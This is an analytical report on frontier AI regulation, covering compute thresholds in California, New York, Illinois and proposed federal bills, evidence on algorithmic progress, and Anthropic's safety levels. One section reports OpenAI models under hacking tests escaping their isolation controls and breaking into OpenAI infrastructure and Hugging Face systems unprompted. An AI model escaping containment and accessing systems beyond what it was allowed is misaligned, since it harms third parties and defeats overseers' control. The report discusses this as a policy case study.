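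A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act from January 1, 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the department can make rules directly, including extra reporting requirements. The act does not expressly let it change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds, but the office can recommend amendments in its annual reports from 2028.

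### Illinois adds outside audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. It was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's and New York's.

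The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before final passage, has the same compute and revenue thresholds. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

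The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the requirements, including its own framework. This makes it harder for a company to ignore one of its thresholds or misreport its safeguards. But the bill doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the company set its thresholds at sensible levels. It also requires no audit of a company that claims to be below 10^26 operations, so no independent party would check the compute figure that determines the company's classification.

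| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
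| Public list of large frontier developers | No | Yes | Yes |

Because the definitions match, a developer needs to classify each model only once for all three states. The definitions may not match for long, since each legislature can change its own law. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a model at 5 × 10^26 would stop being a frontier model there but would still be one in New York and Illinois.

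### Which companies are covered?

Think tanks have disagreed about whether any model exceeds the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reported that a few did, while the Brookings Institution said none did. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, listed three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

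The list of three models is probably too short. All three came out in the first seven months of 2025, and the list had no newer model above the threshold after almost a year of rapid progress. Some newer models may have used less compute, but companies also rarely publish enough information for a good estimate. If the largest training runs reached 10^26 operations around the end of 2024 and kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest in late 2026 would use about 2 × 10^27. None of the three models was Anthropic's, yet the company's 2025 letter on SB 53 described the bill as governing "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

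Frontier developers know how much compute they used to train their models, but the state laws do not require them to publish the figure, even when they release a model. In the EU, developers above the systemic-risk threshold must give the Commission an estimate.

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which companies consider themselves covered and ask why a well-known developer is missing. California's law does not make this possible. The lists will not name models, and they will leave out frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

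## How well training compute tracks capability

California's threshold of 10^26 operations and the EU's of 10^25 make sense only if a model's training compute is a reasonable guide to what it can do. The best evidence for this comes from scaling laws, the regular patterns researchers have found in how a model's "loss", or error in predicting text, falls as training compute increases. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks.

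### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler base their defence of compute on scaling laws. They add that more capable models can do more damage, because criminals can do more with them and more people rely on them. They admit that the links from compute to capability and from capability to harm are loose. On some tasks, models got worse with scale before improving again. The harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope. They therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

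Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds largely on practical grounds. Developers estimate compute before training, so they can tighten security before there is a model to steal. Evading a threshold by using less compute also produces a worse model, if the design and training method stay the same. By contrast, a developer could lower a model's score on one benchmark without making it much less useful. Compute thresholds also exempt small developers, because reaching them is expensive. At $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

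Heim and Koessler also argue that cloud companies could confirm a developer's total training compute without seeing its data or model design. Cloud companies can already do part of this. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they keep records of chip-hours and power use, and software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy. But the accuracy figure assumes that customers cooperate, and the records don't cover hardware that a developer owns. *Beyond Training* points out that developers can also deliberately stay below a compute threshold while giving up less capability than Heim and Koessler suggest.

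### How fast the compute requirement falls

Using less compute makes a model worse only if the training method stays the same, and methods keep improving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured how quickly. They collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all with results on standard collections of text, and started from a scaling law:

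L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens as before, and the other letters are constants they fitted to the data. They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow with the year of publication, which treat a newer model as if it had more parameters and data than it has. The growth of these "effective" amounts measures how much compute better methods save.

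"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold fall each year. Bigger training runs still mattered more than better methods. Between 2014 and 2023, training compute grew about a million-fold, while better methods had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. This supports using compute as a proxy for capability, at least for that period.

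The 2024 study leaves out improvements in post-training, and it measures only text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 benchmarks instead, and combined the results of 179 models into a single capability score. They related this score to compute as follows:

C = k log F + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family share a method. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

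e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer is very sensitive to k, and the three Llama families give anything from no improvement to a 50-fold fall.

Other methods give a similar spread. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models at a given benchmark score, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for an estimate of this kind. At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability level. Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range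 of 2 to 50.

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which today's language models use. Ho reports that in the paper's experiments the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations but 26 times at 3 × 10^16. An efficiency rate measured on large runs may therefore overstate what a developer with little compute can do.

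### Why a fixed threshold errs in both directions

Suppose that a model trained with 10^26 operations can do something dangerous today. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a developer could match that model in two years with:

10^26 ÷ 2^(24 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

In four years, it would take:

10^26 ÷ 2^(48 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 operations

After two years the new model would be far below California's threshold but still above the EU's, and after four it would be below both. Chips also get cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of performance per dollar every 2.1 years. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of matching the original model from $70 million to about $5 million after two years and $360,000 after four.

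Faster estimates of progress give much lower figures:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^22 |

The bottom-right figure in this table should not be taken too literally. At 60-fold a year, it falls to about 8 × 10^18 operations after four years, which a single Nvidia H800 chip could perform in about an hour at peak speed. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that their data did not show that extremely small models could match much larger ones. But even the slowest rate in the table is a problem for a threshold that is never updated. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold until the training runs that matter fit on small, unmonitored clusters.

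Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, by about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that pace, the largest run in four years would use 625 times as much compute as a threshold set at the size of today's largest run. A fixed threshold would therefore cover many models that are ordinary for their time, while still missing some that have the capabilities regulators were worried about. Raising or lowering it would reduce one of these problems but worsen the other.

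A model that probably falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations already scores higher than one above it. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini scores 2.47 at its high setting. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about twice the threshold, and thinks o4-mini probably took fewer than 10^25.

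### How many models will exceed the thresholds?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release. They also assumed that developers would keep dividing training compute between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

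| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that even a threshold of 10^27 would cover 27 models by the end of 2028. When they tested their method on 2020 to 2023, its intervals contained every actual count, but they had built the method using data from those same years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 in its alternative scenarios. Both forecasts use the same database of notable models, so their agreement is only modest support for either. The database also leaves out less prominent models, so both forecasts are more likely to be too low.

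The actual counts are hard to interpret. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out, which fits the forecast. Only two were above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The list that CSIS consulted, from May 2026, had three models above 10^26, the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025, and about fifteen more above 10^25. That total is lower than a year earlier. Since a model's training compute doesn't shrink, the two lists must differ in which models they include or how they estimate compute.

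Outsiders have to estimate most of the figures, so these counts don't show that growth has stopped. Epoch AI rated only 9 of its 33 entries as high-precision. For several others it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When tested on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, whose compute is known, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, while the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it. The figure for GPT-4.5 rose from 6.4 × 10^25 on the 2025 list to above 10^26 on the later one.

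If the forecasts are roughly right, the EU's threshold will cover far more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues thought a regulator should focus on. Kumar and Manning note that the number of models subject to legal duties could differ from the forecast, because EU law imposes no duties for a model available only in China but may impose some on a company that heavily modifies someone else's model.

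### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

Scaling laws describe the first large training run, but developers now get much of a model's ability from later work. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores 2.65 on the 2025 capability scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference about as large as a typical year of progress by the best models.

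In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in the first large training run. They argued that fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to the total, and that counting it would require developers to recalculate the total for every new version. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their advice works poorly for later reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, whose post-training took a much larger share of the compute.

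The EU and the three US states count reinforcement learning by the developer, but adding R1's roughly 20 percent to DeepSeek-V3's total still gives only about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half of the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's. Yet Bommasani and colleagues named R1 as an example of a frontier model in their report to California's governor. A correct total can understate capability because a given number of operations can add much more capability in reinforcement learning than in the first run.

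Distillation weakens the link further because the student model benefits from compute spent on the teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train, according to Epoch AI. Under a rule that counts only the student's training, such a model falls far below its teacher in compute despite being nearly as capable.

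Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers a question. Reasoning models improve their answers by writing out many intermediate steps. Users can also run a model many times and keep the best result, or connect it to tools and let it work for hours. The same trained model can therefore be much more capable in one setting than in another. *Beyond Training* finds that the EU Act, President Biden's executive order and the UK's voluntary approach attach no duties to inference compute.

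| Source of capability | EU systemic-risk threshold | State laws' 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning by the developer | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Not specified |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Not counted | Probably not counted |
| Inference by users | Not counted | Not counted |

Adding inference compute to the training total would not work. A 64,000-token answer from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 5 × 10^15 operations, roughly one part in 700 million of the compute used to train it. The sum of every user's answers would be large, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity. To account for inference, a regulator would have to test what the model can do when it has plenty of time and tools.

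### Is a first filter good enough?

The researcher Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in 2024 for many of these reasons. According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure but reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds. They think compute should only be used to select models for closer examination, and that capability tests should then decide what safeguards each model needs.

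Bommasani and colleagues share this preference for a first filter. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to replace the metric as well as the numerical cutoff.

The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models. If a mediocre model exceeds 10^25, its developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. The argument is much weaker for capable models below the threshold, because they miss the closer examination. The European Commission can still designate such a model, but California has no equivalent power. Heim and Koessler say other laws partly deal with dangerous small models. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, but GPT-5 and R1 suggest it can happen within one generation of models.

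The strongest reply from defenders of compute thresholds is that the alternatives are harder to use. One is "effective compute", which multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency of its training method. This would in principle correct for algorithmic progress, but regulators would need to know how fast that progress is. With Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year, the correction factor after four years could be from 16 to about 6 million. Capability tests avoid that problem but can't give early notice. Compute is hard to replace for that purpose, though it is a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

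### A threshold relative to the largest runs

Erben and colleagues considered tying the EU's threshold to the largest training run so far. In the version that Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months. Duties would then apply to any new model released in the next three months with at least a tenth as much training compute. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff from a tenth to about a third would reduce the median to between 6 and 8.

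The steady number would make a regulator's workload much easier to plan, but it would not solve the problems with developers' planning and companies' disclosures that Erben and colleagues saw in the idea. A relative threshold is also still based on compute, so it can cover a weaker model and miss a better one. With Grok-3 as the largest run, at 4.6 × 10^26 by Epoch AI's estimate, the cutoff would be 4.6 × 10^25. That would cover a new model with the compute of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023 but not one with the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far better model from 2025.

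### Regulating the developer

The other fix is to attach duties to the company. A law might cover everything built by a developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computing in a year. It would cover a small but capable model such as o4-mini because OpenAI made it, whatever the model's training compute. Spending on experiments, teacher models and synthetic data would also count toward the threshold, even though most of it never appears in a single model's compute total.

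Brundage and colleagues make a related case for auditing companies as a whole. They argue that risk comes from the combination of a company's AI systems, its hardware and how it makes decisions, so testing one model in isolation can give the wrong answer. A company can also cause harm with a model it uses only internally. Auditing companies still requires a way to choose which ones, and they use how close a company's models are to the best ones, not compute.

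The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 came close to this by making a covered company's duties apply to all its foundation models. Restoring that provision would cover distilled and heavily post-trained models from the largest companies, but not a dangerous model that a newcomer builds cheaply. As efficiency improves, more newcomers will be able to build one.

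## The 2026 dispute over where to draw the line

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed making California's threshold of 10^26 operations the national one. Their proposal was part of a U.S. House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, Anthropic began arguing for a threshold of 10^25 that would apply only to large developers. The dispute continued for the rest of the year, and by November some proposals relied on neither number.

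### The FRONTIER Act's definition

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill based on it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" by the developer. The wording is nearly the same as California's. But the bill separately defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. That definition suits the bill's reporting duties better than its compute count, because releasing weights requires no training.

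The bill differs more from California's law in how it sorts companies. To enter a higher tier, a company must meet thresholds for both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
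| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to ongoing assessment by a government-licensed organisation |

A start-up with $400 million in annual revenue and billions in training costs does not count as large under California law, but it would under this bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the spending test for this reason and expects it to reveal what Safe Superintelligence, a secretive start-up, has been doing. That may be too optimistic, because the large tier also requires more than $50 million in revenue, which excludes a company that spends billions but sells almost nothing.

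The compute threshold also limits what the government could do in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal possible. The Secretary could not use this power against a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it was. States might not be able to fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new requirements that frontier developers publish catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents.

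A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, accounting for improvements in algorithms and hardware. These instructions conflict, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, which only Congress could do.

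Raising the threshold would address the opposite problem, in which ordinary models come to exceed it. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they could grow 25-fold between reviews.

### A definition that moves with the frontier

In late August, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, published Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, which objects to fixing any number in law. Maldonado argues that the threshold of 10^26 has no strong technical basis and cites an Epoch AI projection that more than 200 models will exceed it by 2030.

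Maldonado calls the cost of covering ordinary models a "compliance tax", because their developers would have to pay for audits and risk frameworks that do little for safety. Maldonado also warns about capable models that fall below the threshold. Developers can make these by distillation, or by shrinking a large model through pruning (removing parameters that contribute little) or quantization (storing each parameter with less precision).

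Under the proposed remedy, Congress would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, consult companies, write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, and update it regularly. Maldonado points to the EU's "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models.

The EU's approach has the same weakness as other relative definitions, though, because a model can drop out of the category without becoming any less dangerous. Maldonado wants the category to stay relatively small, but that may not be possible if it also has to reflect how dangerous models are.

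If CAISI set the definition, it could at least correct mistakes in both directions, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows changes in only one. But developers would have less certainty, since the definition might change before they finish a model.

### Anthropic's draft and the objection to 10^25

Anthropic's lower threshold got much more attention in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI and crypto adviser in 2025, attacked the draft on X. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post. Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and said that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies". But he argued that the bill as written would eventually "sweep in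 most of Silicon Valley" and hurt start-ups.

Sacks was right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, since GPT-4 had probably exceeded it by 2023. Many start-ups can also afford a training run of that size, which costs about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, and the price keeps falling.

But a start-up that exceeded 10^25 would be covered only if it was also a large developer, so its protection depends on how the law defines "large". Neither California's test nor the FRONTIER Act's would cover most of Silicon Valley soon. Very few start-ups would meet California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. To meet the FRONTIER Act's test, a company would have to spend at least $1 billion on AI in three years, more than 140 times the cost of that $7 million training run.

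The company-size limit offers start-ups weaker protection in the long run. As training gets cheaper, almost every serious AI developer will be able to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and company size will then almost entirely determine who is covered. If nobody updates the dollar amounts, inflation and the growth of the industry will bring in more companies. A start-up could also become covered when a large company buys it, if the law counts affiliates together, as California's does. Even a strict size test leaves large companies with duties for unremarkable models, so the limit protects start-ups but doesn't make 10^25 FLOP a good measure of the frontier.

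There is still a good case for the lower number, because a threshold of 10^26 will miss more and more capable models as training methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. It will reach 10^25 after:

t = log 10 ÷ log r years

Using the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in about 2.3 years at a 2.7-fold yearly fall, about 1.3 years at a sixfold fall, and one year at a tenfold fall. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore keep covering the capability for a year or two longer than one of 10^26. That is useful, but the threshold would still need to change later.

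### Safety advocates' objections

Many AI safety advocates also disliked Anthropic's draft, mostly because of how it would regulate covered models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence or government standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

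Anthropic's draft would also require the Commerce Department to get a federal court's approval before blocking a dangerous model. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

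| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25, for large developers |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Certify themselves |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary issues an order, which courts can review | The Commerce Department petitions a court |
| Standards for evaluators | The Commerce Department sets and updates them | The department has no power to set them |

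Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53. Anthropic's version would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim considers this especially hard to defend because the bill gives the Commerce Department no power to set stricter standards later, so any improvement would need a new act of Congress. But he praises the draft's rules on company security and thinks its provisions on failed containment and automated AI research improve on the FRONTIER Act.

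Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

None of these objections is a reason to prefer 10^26 to 10^25. Congress could combine Anthropic's threshold with the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators and emergency orders. Which bill was stricter, as written, depended on the model. The FRONTIER Act would not treat a large developer's model at 5 × 10^25 as a frontier model, so even a self-certified evaluator would be more than the act required. For a model above 10^26 from one of the biggest companies, the FRONTIER Act was clearly stricter.

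### California after the Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July had already raised doubts about California's law. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

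*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. They were probably referring to the harm an incident must cause, not to training compute, since SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Their statement therefore doesn't show that the models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not by itself have made the incident reportable.

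Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead. That bill had the same compute threshold, so its advantage would have come from stricter duties rather than from covering smaller models. The FRONTIER Act would fix the reporting gap more directly by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. The compute threshold would then matter, because the same break-in by a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would still not count.

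The incident also changed what people asked of Congress. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups sent the Senate a letter asking for binding safety standards set by the government instead of by companies, with mandatory independent audits. They also wanted states to keep the right to go further, and a different compute threshold would not have met these demands.

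That month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's emergency services office and four outside advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI.

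The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and have a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

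None of these recommendations includes a new compute threshold. A standard for every AI company would not need one, and it would cover developers whose models are well below 10^26 operations. But the announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and it would make little sense to put a small firm adapting a chatbot through the same testing as OpenAI. If legislators want different duties for different companies, they will still need a way to distinguish them, and they could keep the 10^26 threshold.

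Whether they do may become clear in 2027. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations. The same week, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. The danger from research on recursive self-improvement depends largely on how a company uses its models internally, and training compute gives very little information about that.

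### Frontier models below 10^26

In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. If he counted FLOP the way the laws require, those models are not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. They would not be frontier models under the July version of the FRONTIER Act either, so the Commerce Secretary could not have used that version's emergency power against them.

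This is more direct evidence against the threshold than outside estimates, because Anthropic knows how much compute it used. It is also a reason not to assume that leading models used far more than 10^26 operations just because the largest training runs have been growing quickly.

McCandlish did not name the models, so it is unclear whether they include Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department restricted in June. McCandlish also did not give each model's training compute. If legislators moved the threshold to 10^25 operations, it would cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 but not one trained with 9 × 10^24, so it is impossible to tell from the statement how many Claude models Anthropic's own proposal would add.

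McCandlish also doesn't give the counting method. If the totals leave out reinforcement learning, which California counts, some of these models could be above the threshold. Synthetic data could matter too, since California's law doesn't specify whether to count it. The statement supports the lower threshold that Anthropic had been proposing, so a published total for each model would make it much more useful.

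"Most" also suggests that at least one model exceeded 10^26, which would make Anthropic a frontier developer in California. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would then have extended the company's duties to its smaller models, but the final law does not.

### A government-set hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, would classify models by how dangerous they are. It names no author, organisation or sponsor, and reads like the outline of a bill. Its main criticism is that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

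Under the proposal, NIST would work with the Energy Department's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define a common set of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

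This would fix a weakness in SB 53, which enforces whatever capability thresholds a company chooses. Two companies whose models reached the same hazard level would need the same safeguards, and neither could reduce its duties by rewriting its own policy. The levels would also be public, unlike the White House's test for covered frontier models. A small model that was very good at hacking could fall into a high level regardless of how much compute its developer had used.

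The proposal is based on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, and scientists understand fairly well how a given amount can harm people. There is no comparable measurement for AI. Because fine-tuning, tools and extra time all change what a model can do, the agencies would have to decide which version to test and when to test it again. Six months is a short time for this, since the European Commission has still not specified benchmarks for its own capability test.

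Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside companies and check safeguards while models were being built, much as bank examiners work inside large financial institutions. Their full access to facilities and models should make it harder for a company to understate a model's abilities. But the government would have to choose the companies before testing their models, and the proposal identifies the companies only as those "developing the most advanced AI models".

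## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

AI companies were setting hazard levels for their own models well before anyone proposed that the US government do so. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out a scale of "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The policy requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, just as laboratories need stricter containment for more dangerous pathogens.

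In the original scale, ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited extent. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later. It also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

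At first, an ASL described both a model and its safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed the term to the safeguards and added separate "capability thresholds", which determine the safeguards a model needs. The most important threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A model above that threshold had to meet a deployment standard, which limits what users can get from the model, and a security standard, which protects its weights from theft.

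### Effective compute and when to test

Under the 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic had to carry out a new comprehensive assessment when effective compute had risen fourfold since the last one, or when six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method.

Suppose Anthropic had tested a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, and then trained another with 8 × 10^24 using a method twice as efficient. The increase in effective compute would be:

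2 × (8 × 10^24) ÷ (4 × 10^24) = 4

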